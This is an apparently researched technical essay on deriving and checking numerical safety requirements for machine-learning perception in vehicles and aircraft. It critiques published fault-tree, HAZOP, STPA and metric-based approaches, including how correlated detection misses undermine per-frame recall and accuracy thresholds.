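In the stop-sign example, with figures invented for illustration, the engineers tolerate 10 entries into the intersection without stopping per million approaches and reserve 4 of them for failures of the planner and the brakes. If the camera is the only source of information about signs, the detector may miss 6 signs in a million. If the car also has a map that lacks one sign in 100, it misses a sign only when the map and the detector both miss it. The detector may then miss 6 signs in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

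This credit for redundancy assumes that the detector performs equally well on mapped and unmapped signs. Suppose it misses 5% of the unmapped signs, many of them temporary ones at roadworks, and 1 in 10,000 of the mapped ones. Its overall miss rate is still 6 in 10,000, so it meets its requirement. But map and detector now fail together at 5 signs in 10,000, more than 80 times the share of the budget allocated to perception. The engineers could avoid this by applying the limit of 6 in 10,000 to unmapped signs alone, since the car depends on the detector only for those.

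Delseny and colleagues distinguish three situations by comparing the model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is much higher, better software engineering will not help, and the system needs an independent mitigation to filter out the model's errors. If the two are of the same order, the system can use the model without that mitigation, but engineers must count the model's errors together with ordinary engineering faults. If the uncertainty is much lower, ordinary faults dominate and the existing standards are enough. A camera-based detector on a public road is presumably in the first situation, so its requirement depends heavily on how independent the mitigation is.

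Oboril and colleagues multiply probabilities in a similar way, but the other factor in their model is the traffic. A collision requires both a perception error and a dangerous situation, such as a stationary vehicle ahead, and the collision rate is

λ = Σ λₚ × p_S

where λₚ is the rate of perception errors of one type and p_S is the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The sum covers errors that understate the danger and errors that overstate it. Only errors that change the planner's judgement count. For example, the vehicle ahead may be closer than the safe distance while the car perceives it as further away than that. Using recordings from German motorways, they find that a million hours between failures requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. The model treats errors and situations as independent, but fog can hide a stationary car and also cause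 the queue in which it is standing.

In the formula's units, that rate is one error per 100,000 hours. If every image the model got wrong counted as an error, a model processing ten images a second could get only one in 3.6 billion wrong. No realistic set of labelled images could demonstrate this. The model can meet its requirement only because the rest of the system can ignore isolated errors. In the motorway data, for example, a false alarm had to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences. Deriving an error rate per image therefore requires a rule for how many images the model must get wrong before it counts as a failure.

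### Failure probabilities for software

Fault trees traditionally contain probabilities only for hardware, because manufacturers can estimate how often parts wear out or radiation flips bits in memory. Software does not wear out, and a program that handles an input correctly once will do so again. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, they assign a development assurance level, which requires a more rigorous process when the effects of a failure are more severe. According to Delseny and colleagues, ISO 26262 similarly recognises random errors in hardware, but for software it considers only systematic errors, which engineers can remove by changing the design.

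A trained network that has stopped learning is just as deterministic, and the same image always produces the same output. What varies is which image comes next. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in operation. Dong and colleagues use the same quantity, the "probability of misclassification per random input", and describe it as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, which reliability engineers already apply to conventional software.

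The same mathematics applies to a network and an ordinary program, since an input to a program also has some probability of triggering a bug. But developers treat the errors differently. They remove a bug when they find it and aim for a program without any, whereas they release a network knowing that it will get a certain share of inputs wrong. Delseny and colleagues therefore argue that a model's specification should include the acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. Pai expects aviation rules to require developers to relate safety objectives to a model's performance metrics, as some regulatory publications already propose.

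The resulting failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. If an airline starts flying to a snowy airport, Pr(x) changes, and the failure probability changes with it, even though the software is the same. Tests measure errors per image, but safety engineers work with failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues convert one into the other by estimating how often the model has something to recognise. With an error rate of 10⁻³, a model that meets one obstacle a minute in a city fails 0.06 times per hour, while the same model meeting one obstacle an hour in the countryside fails 0.001 times per hour. This conversion assumes the model has only one chance to recognise each obstacle, whereas a real camera sees each obstacle in many images.

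### The aircraft braking alert

Pai works through a case with many images per object, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. The system warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A forward-facing camera feeds a neural network that looks for the sign in each image. Post-processing software examines 12 successive images and confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not. A controller then triggers the alert. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out.

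The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a malfunction of the alert as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component fails to confirm. The analysis halves this figure to allow for an average of two No Entry signs per flight, which gives an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this objective per taxi operation, although the halving suggests a limit per sign.

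To turn the objective into a requirement on the network, Pai treats the 12 images as 12 independent trials with the same miss probability p. The component fails to confirm a sign when it misses at least 7 images, and the binomial formula gives the probability of this as

Pr(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where M is the number of misses and C(12, i) the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the objective at p ≈ 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network must have a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. At exactly 0.1, the formula gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the objective.

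The limit on p depends on the confirmation rule as well as the objective. By the same formula, requiring only 5 detections would raise the limit to about 0.17, and requiring 7 would lower it to about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues combined 5 detections with a miss probability of up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. The binomial formula gives about 4 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 for that combination, twice the objective. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai covers only situations in which a sign is present, and he concedes that leaving out per-image false positives makes the requirements too optimistic.

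Another of his requirements, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for the 12 images, fits badly with the rest. The ratio is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. If it limits every approach, 3 misses out of 12 already exceed it, although the confirmation rule allows 6. A network with independent misses at a rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it on about one approach in nine.

### How many images to test

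A measured miss rate differs from the true one by chance, so Pai also derives a number of samples. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of η independent samples lies further than a tolerance ε from the true value:

Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

The tolerance is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012. Pai limits the probability of exceeding it to 0.001, and solving for η gives 26,393 independent samples. The samples must also represent operating conditions, which is a data requirement.

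Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the samples, it may require more of them than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 0.1, it would reduce the number to about 6,800. He also suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to determine the size of the training set, but this is doubtful because the inequality in this form applies only to a model chosen without looking at the samples. Formulas that account for fitting the model to its training data give much looser bounds. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, with a large network and a far stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁵, such a formula requires around 10¹⁵ training samples.

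Whether the images are independent matters more here than the choice of formula. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. If images from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than a single image, and in the worst case the team needs 26,393 approaches.

### Testing the independence assumption

The 6-of-12 rule is a form of redundancy that uses successive images instead of separate sensors. It turns a miss rate of 1 in 10 per image into about 1 in 20,000 per approach, but this 2,000-fold reduction depends entirely on the misses being independent. Pai's figures for the aircraft suggest how similar the images are. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and the system must detect the sign from at most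 85 metres away. Reacting takes 46 metres and braking takes 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images. The images would be roughly a tenth of a second apart, and the distance to the sign would shrink by less than a quarter between the first and the last, so haze or low sun that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

In his section on threats to validity, Pai acknowledges that the binomial model's condition of independence is "not met", because the images form a correlated series and the network, which has no memory, passes the dependence on to its responses. He defends the derivation by saying that the requirements meet the objective "by construction" and that the model is used only to set requirements, not to verify them. Verification must use real, correlated sequences. He adds that random misses lie between the ideal case of a network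 that is always right and the worst case of one that is consistently wrong, and concludes that the derived requirements are the tolerable worst case.

The appeal to construction is circular because it relies on the binomial formula, which is valid only for independent images. Random misses are also not the worst case for a given average recall. A network that misses every image on one approach in ten, and none on the others, has a recall of 0.9. It meets the per-image requirement but fails to confirm 1 sign in 10, a failure rate 500 times the objective.

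A better defence is that setting a requirement is separate from verifying it. Pai's list of requirements still includes the original objective of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, and a team that tests this on real sequences would discover a network that meets the recall requirement but misses the objective. The recall of 0.9 is then a target for development, and the evidence for safety comes from the test on sequences. But a supplier who receives only the recall requirement could meet it and still deliver an unsafe detector.

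Pai does not calculate how much correlation his margin can tolerate, so the next table presents an original calculation with a beta-binomial model. In this model, each approach has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the images within an approach are independent given that rate. The average miss rate is α/(α + β), here 0.1, and the correlation between any two images of the same approach is 1/(α + β + 1).

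| Correlation between images | Chance of missing an image, given a miss in another | Probability of at least 7 misses in 12 | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.0081 | about 40 |
| 1 (all images fail together) | 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of about 0.011 eliminates the whole margin. With this correlation, a miss in one image raises the chance of a miss in another from 10% to only 11%. This correlation also corresponds to a miss rate that varies between approaches with a standard deviation of just over 3 percentage points, and a change in the weather could easily cause that much variation. At a correlation of 0.1, the average miss rate would have to fall from 0.1 to just under 0.009 to meet the objective.

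A more concrete case gives a similar result. Suppose that on 1 approach in 20 the sun is low behind the sign and the network misses half the images, while on the others it misses about 8%. The average miss rate is still 0.1, but the component fails to confirm the sign on 39% of the low-sun approaches, and these failures alone are nearly 100 times the tolerable number.

### How perception errors cluster

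Published evidence that misses cluster is better than the evidence of how strongly they cluster. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) state that detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated, because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Standard trackers treat failures as independent, but Motro and Ghosh gave each tracked object a hidden property, "detectable" or not, that tends to persist from one time step to the next. This improved tracking with all three detectors they tried on KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings, which is indirect evidence that failures persist in real data.

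They illustrate the effect with a car in KITTI that a detector misses for three time steps, probably because it is far away and its black surfaces absorb the lidar's laser light. Before the gap, the tracker assigns a probability of 99.9% to the car's existence. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 5%, three in a row reduce this to 11%, although the car is still there. If the hidden property has a half-life of one time step, the probability only falls to 87.5%, which implies that three successive misses are about 56 times as likely as under independence. The half-life is assumed, so the comparison shows how sensitive the result is to clustering but does not measure how strongly misses cluster.

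The same half-life gives a rough estimate for the braking alert. If the correlation between misses halved with each further image, it would average about 0.15 over all pairs in a 12-image window, more than ten times what Pai's margin allows. The beta-binomial model assumes the same correlation for every pair, so it would not predict the exact failure rate here, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion probably does not depend on the model.

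Some misses are isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a "momentarily missed detection" as one where the detector's score in an image is below 0.6 and at most 90% of its score in the previous image, while the images before and after both score at least 0.5. A 6-of-12 rule handles such misses well. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect on whether the car avoided a collision than how often it detected the vehicle. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

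The timing of a gap matters too. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models perception failures in a single braking state and in all of them, and compares the resulting accident probabilities. The binomial formula treats any 7 misses alike, regardless of when they occur.

A team can measure the correlation on its own detector if it keeps the test images in order and grouped by approach, but not if it shuffles them as single images. With independent images and a miss rate of 0.1, the number of misses per approach has a variance of 1.08. A correlation of 0.011 raises the variance to 1.21, a difference that should be detectable with a few thousand approaches.

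The team can also test the objective directly, with each approach as one trial. About 15,000 independent approaches with no unconfirmed signs would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000. This is nearly seven times the 2,200 approaches that supply 26,393 images, but it requires no assumption about the images within an approach. Direct testing is feasible here because the objective is lenient. A limit of one failure in a billion would require about 3 billion trials, so engineers would have to rely on redundancy and on arguments that the redundant parts fail independently.

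### Hazards that no failure rate describes

A fault tree contains only the events its creators thought of. Dong and colleagues find these events with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts combines each part of a system, and each flow between parts, with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to imagine deviations from the intended behaviour. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and possible mitigations. Dong and colleagues then link causes to consequences in chains of events, which become branches of the fault tree. In the underwater vehicle, one chain leads from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance.

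Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend HAZOP to learned components in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They apply it to the whole system, the model's life cycle, and the model's internal layers. At the system level, "no action" on the flow from camera to classifier can send the underwater vehicle on an erratic path. One mitigation is acoustic guidance, which relies on a different sensor. At the life-cycle level, "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy. New guide words include "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label properly.

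Qi and colleagues list keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X" as one mitigation. HAZOP can show that such a threshold is needed but offers no way to calculate it. Engineers can calculate it with a fault tree once they have a tolerable rate for the hazard. Qi and colleagues also try to connect the levels with a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities. They use only illustrative probabilities in their example and leave the network's practical use as an open problem.

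STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from control rather than from deviations in components. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. They then look for unsafe control actions: a required action that is missing, one that causes danger, one that comes too early or too late, or one that stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they ask how each could happen, including when every component works as specified. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to conduct and communicate, and leave a hierarchical analysis with STPA for future work.

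A late braking alert is an unsafe control action, and it can occur without any failure. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 35 knots instead of 30. Reacting and braking now take 81 of the 85 metres, and the aircraft covers the remaining 4 metres in about 0.2 seconds, long enough for two or three images. Even if the network detects the sign in every image, the aircraft can no longer stop in time once the software has counted six detections, so higher recall would not help. The analysis instead produces a timing constraint, for instance that the system must confirm the sign while the aircraft still has room to stop at its actual speed.

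Pai's fault tree cannot produce this constraint. In line with recommended practice, it excludes logic errors in conventional software. Its event for the learned component covers only failure to confirm a sign, so confirming a sign too late at 35 knots counts as a success.

| Method | Starting point | Result for a learned sign detector | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A hazard with a tolerable rate | A maximum failure probability, which a confirmation rule turns into a miss rate per image | Events missing from the tree, and dependence between events that it treats as independent |
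| HAZOP, as extended by Qi and colleagues | Deviations in components, data flows and the model's development | Causes and mitigations, including labelling errors and attacks, with thresholds left open | Combinations that no guide word suggests, and the size of each risk |
| STPA | Control actions that would be unsafe | Constraints on timing, feedback and operating conditions | How often an unsafe action may occur, and loops that the analysts did not draw |

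STPA is also well suited to finding the problem of the planner that waits for a stop sign to appear in five successive images. In the control loop, the planner is the controller and the list of detected objects is its feedback, so an analyst who asks why the planner might brake too late has to find out what it does with that list. A fault tree with separate events for "perception misses the sign" and "planner fails" can omit this case even if both probabilities are correct, because neither component has failed.

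The results of STPA can also change the numbers in the fault tree. If the engineers decide that the alert must work at 35 knots, they need a detector with a longer range, a faster camera or a different confirmation rule. Each would change the number of images or how similar they are, so the permissible miss rate of 0.124 would no longer apply and the engineers would have to derive a new one.

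## Choosing the performance metric and its threshold

Pai's recall of 0.9 came from one hazard and one kind of error, a missed sign. A detector can also report signs that do not exist or misplace real ones, and development teams like a single score for comparing models. Someone therefore has to choose the metric, set its threshold and explain why a model that passes is good enough for the car. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, note that AMLAS clarifies what developers must demonstrate at this step but offers no detailed method for doing so.

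Researchers at York published two worked examples in 2025 that translate system-level safety requirements into numerical requirements for machine-learning components. A reader can check each step by looking for a component, real or hypothetical, that would meet the lower-level requirement but violate the one above it. If there is one, the step needs a further assumption or a stricter threshold.

### From missed stop signs to 95% of frames

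Hawkins starts his stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 from a vehicle-level analysis, which fixes how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The number of signs that the car expects to meet over that distance then gives a tolerable probability of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames (the single images of a video), so the system architect specifies how many frames with a detection the car needs for a safe response. Speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the sign must be at that point. From these considerations, Hawkins derives three requirements on the ML component:

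- SR1: it correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it does not report one, with a limit of 99% per frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The example gives these results but no figures for the tolerable misses, the signs per 1,000 miles, the frames needed per sign or the maximum speed, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95%. The 80 metres is at least plausible, because a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance from up to 46 mph (d = vt + v²/2a).

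SR1 is measured per frame, whereas the requirement above it is measured per sign. Suppose the car encounters 1,000 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one. A detector that recognizes 19 of every 20 signs in every frame, but never recognizes the twentieth, is right in 95% of frames. It therefore satisfies SR1 even though it misses 50 signs. SR1 is sufficient only if the missed frames are spread thinly across all the signs, an assumption that failed for the aircraft braking alert.

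Misses can also cluster in a single approach. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, a car covers the last 80 metres in 6 seconds and records about 179 frames. If four approaches in five are flawless, the fifth may contain about 45 consecutive misses. At constant speed, that is a gap of 1.5 seconds or 20 metres, and SR1 allows it to fall in the last 20 metres before the sign. Whether the car still stops depends on the object database, which stores the detector's reports. Hawkins mentions that the database has finite capacity, so it has to merge and discard objects. If it drops a sign after one second without confirmation, the planner can lose the sign while the car is still braking for it.

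The wording of SR2 is ambiguous. Taken literally, "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" allows false detections in 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that at least 99% of the frames without a sign must be free of false detections. At 30 frames a second, the remaining 1% amounts to a false detection every 3.3 seconds, or 1,080 an hour. A car that braked for each of these would be unusable, so SR2 is adequate only if later software ignores the isolated ones. If false detections were independent, requiring detections in five successive frames would reduce them to roughly one in 90,000 hours. But Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as possible causes, and a board stays in view over successive frames. If the network mistook each board for a stop sign throughout 90 frames, it could do so for 12 boards an hour and still meet the 99% requirement.

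### What mean average precision leaves out

Hawkins then merges the three requirements into one that developers can use for training and testing. MLR1 requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for detecting stop signs.

The first of the metric's two parts is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the box the detector draws around an object with the box a person drew when labelling the image. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 0.5 for the Pascal VOC benchmark and 0.7 for KITTI. MLR1 does not specify a threshold.

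The second ingredient is the confidence score that the detector attaches to each box. Developers choose the score above which the car accepts a detection. A lower cut-off raises recall but usually reduces precision, the share of accepted detections that are correct. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

where p(r) is the precision at recall r, and zero beyond the highest recall that the detector reaches. The mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same.

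A detector that finds the sign in 92% of the relevant frames and never raises a false alarm would have an AP of 0.92, because its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and zero beyond that. It would pass MLR1 but fail SR1 at every cut-off. Since precision cannot exceed 1, an AP of 0.90 guarantees only that recall reaches 0.90 at some cut-off, which may not be the one used in the car. Raising the cut-off to suppress false alarms lowers recall on the road but leaves the AP unchanged.

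A detector can also pass MLR1 with too many false detections, because AP depends on the mix of images in the test set. For example, a test set might have 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. If a detector finds 96% of the signs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the empty frames, with the false alarms spread evenly over the confidence scores, its precision is 960/1,010, or 95%, and its AP is about 0.91. It passes MLR1 with five times the false detections that SR2 permits. On a real journey, where perhaps one frame in 100 shows a stop sign, the same detector's precision would be 16%.

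IoU is hard to match to a position requirement because it has no unit of length. Suppose the car estimates its distance to a sign from the size of the box. A box 1.41 times too wide and too high has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct one, which meets the Pascal VOC threshold, but it makes a sign at 40 metres appear to be at 28. That error is about ten times the 1.2 metres SR3 allows. Staying within that limit requires an IoU of about 0.94 at 40 metres and 0.80 at 10 metres, so no single IoU threshold corresponds to a fixed limit in metres. A car that measures distance with lidar would depend less on the size of the box.

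Hawkins requires a justification that the 0.90 threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, and warns that using a composite metric requires understanding how its parts combine. His use case, which he presents as a single iteration of the process, does not include this justification. For SR3, he says developers would have to show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This implication is backwards. It would prove that the metric never rejects a sign whose position is acceptable, but safety depends on the metric rejecting every sign whose position is unacceptable. *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis* stresses the same distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions on a component. Meeting sufficient conditions can prove that the vehicle is safe, and failing a necessary one can prove that it is unsafe.

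Such counterexamples also exist for real planning software. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) constructed planner inputs that scored very highly on various perception metrics but still led to planning failures. They used a search algorithm similar to those that find images that fool a classifier.

The obvious fix is to keep the three requirements separate. A team could set one threshold for recall at the cut-off the car will use, one for false detections per hour of ordinary driving, and one for position error in metres at each range of distances. Hawkins separates the errors again when he chooses the final model from the candidates that pass. He looks for the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives, considering how each affects the vehicle.

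### From failures per hour to an accuracy of 0.889

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (69 mph) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

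| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's lateral position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker extrapolates from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections and misses, with fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
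| ML model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below 0.66 metres for correct detections |

The 94 frames and the 0.94 seconds imply 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds. In the centre of the lane, the car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, and an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. But the perception requirement does not limit the size of shorter errors, so a position that is wrong by 2 metres for 1.4 seconds satisfies it. The case study assumes a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If that applies sideways, a car steered towards the false position at that acceleration would reach the marking after 0.8 seconds, or 80 frames. Meeting the perception requirement therefore guarantees the vehicle requirement only if the controller steers more gently than that, which is an assumption about a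 part outside perception.

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a sentence template for component-level requirements, with slots for the context, the condition, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which the threshold applies, the probability of failure and the confidence. The slot for the number of inputs can limit runs of errors, but the model-level requirements no longer use it. Without that limit, a model can meet an accuracy threshold of 0.889 even if it gets 200 frames in a row wrong, provided the other 1,800 in the test are right.

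The accuracy threshold comes from a model of correlated errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues first set aside systematic failures, which a particular input triggers every time. Developers must eliminate these, and if they find a reproducible failure during validation, they must go back through the safety process. For failures that persist over successive images, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume in their case study an initial failure rate P that grows by a factor of 1.05, and require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report the solution as P < 0.027, an accuracy of at least 0.973.

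The paper does not print the equation, but one candidate reproduces the figure:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This gives P = 0.027. If the published value came from this equation, it rests on a flawed calculation, because each factor should be the probability that the error continues into the next frame, but the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards and the last is about 27. With every factor capped at 1, the same target would permit a P of 0.24.

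The answer also depends heavily on how persistent the errors are, and the case study includes no measurement to support the factor of 1.05. The next table contains original calculations for the same target, a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that all frames in a given run of 143 are wrong.

| Assumption about successive frames | Tolerable error rate per frame | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
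| Growth by 1.05 per frame, capped at certainty | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Growth by 1.05 per frame, without a cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| An error continues into the next frame with probability 0.9 | 0.0019 | 0.998 |
| An error continues into the next frame with probability 0.95 | 0.0000009 | 0.999999 |

At 31 metres per second, the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so a persistence probability of 0.95 is not extreme. Accuracy figures mean little here until someone has measured the persistence.

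The paper also does not explain why the target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about an eighth of the perception budget, which is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. An hour contains roughly 2,500 separate windows of 143 frames, so if the target applies to each window, the hourly probability could reach 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times the budget.

Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on a threshold of 0.889 instead of 0.973. They write that in practice they balance the higher figure against architectural mitigations and the results of offline validation. The lower threshold raises the tolerable error rate from 0.027 to 0.111, a factor of about four. Mitigations can justify a weaker threshold, as the map of stop signs did, but they quantify neither the mitigations nor the validation results.

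The thresholds for recall and precision come from two further limits. Wrong frames may make up at most 0.027 of the total, and frames without a detection at most 0.798. The second limit matches the solution of P⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats frames as independent, although the first is based on the assumption that they are not. The resulting thresholds, a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, are also too weak for the first limit. They keep the error rate below 0.027 only if no more than about 29% of the frames contain a marking. If all frames do, which is closer to what one expects on a highway, accuracy is about 0.906. That meets the adopted accuracy threshold of 0.889 but not the 0.973 that the first limit requires.

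The last model requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, a model with a typical error of 0.81 metres passes, which is more than the error allowed for perception. If it refers to the square root, the units agree, but the limit still applies to an average. In a test of 2,000 frames, a model could be 2 metres off in 200 consecutive frames and exact in the rest, and still pass with a root mean squared error of 0.63 metres.

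Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations to a follow-up paper, which does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Their case study is still the more useful of the two for checking the reasoning. It links every model requirement to a parent requirement and a paragraph of justification, so readers can find the gaps.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Accuracy, recall and mAP do not account for whether a 40 mph sign was read as 30 or as 70. Several groups have designed metrics that weight an error by its likely consequence, which requires a model of how the car would respond to the wrong output.

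The oldest approach is to ask experts. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways in which a part can fail and ranks them by their effects. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted it to classifiers under the name CFMEA, a method that identifies failure modes and risk levels in perception models, according to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to misread traffic signs, such as a limit of 60 km/h read as 120. The general idea fits into a simple formula:

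risk = Σ P(i read as j) × w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is the severity of taking sign i for sign j. Suppose reading 60 as 50 has a severity of 1 and reading it as 120 a severity of 100. A classifier that reads 2% of the signs as 50 has a risk of 0.02. One that errs on only 1%, half of them as 50 and half as 120, has a risk of 0.505, about 25 times as high. The weights are valid for a planner that obeys whatever sign it receives. A planner that compares the sign with a map would need different ones.

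Volk and colleagues calculate the severity from the traffic situation. Their metric dates from about 2020, despite the later publication year. It combines a score for detection and a score for tracking, both between 0 and 1:

S = w_D S_D + w_T S_T

The weights w_D and w_T add up to 1. In each frame, the metric identifies undetected objects that would come closer to the car than a safe distance and estimates how severe a collision with them would be. It then multiplies both scores by a factor for the worst case: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects with 100% precision, but the score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist in the car's way. Over a set of KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety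 score (0.46 against 0.48).

The safe distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for gaps between vehicles, so using the score assumes that those gaps are enough for the planner. The score can also be too lenient. In a simulated rural scene with only two objects, a third detector scored 0.79, which counts as "very good", even though its recall was 0.14.

More recent metrics extend the idea. *EPSM* (2025) combines object detection with lane detection, since errors in one can change the danger of errors in the other. In tests on the DeepAccident dataset, it identified safety-critical errors that conventional metrics missed. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a planning-aware average precision, which counts only objects that are visible and significantly affect motion planning, and compares the corners of boxes instead of their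 centres. Leaving out hidden objects suits a planner that reacts only to what the sensors currently detect, but works less well for one that slows down for a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van.

### Asking a planner

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, replaced hand-made weights with a planner. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Given a map and the surrounding objects, the network predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds, as a probability for each cell of a grid. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares the prediction from the true objects with the prediction from the detected ones:

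PKL = Σ D(p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects))

The sum runs over the future time steps, x is the car's position, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The sum is 0 if the detector's errors don't change the plan.

The researchers removed vehicles from scenes one group at a time and found that PKL penalised the loss of near and fast vehicles more, whereas the benchmark's score, NDS, hardly changed. They also showed online workers 75 scenes in which the two metrics differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task. The result supports PKL as a match for lay intuition about danger, but the study did not measure collisions.

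PKL inherits any weakness of the planner it uses. The cell that Philion and colleagues' planner rated most likely was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 metres from the car's actual position. They also assume that other road users do not react to the car during the prediction. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores of this type are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers should verify the planner before using it for evaluation. A supplier therefore could not reuse one manufacturer's PKL threshold for another manufacturer's car.

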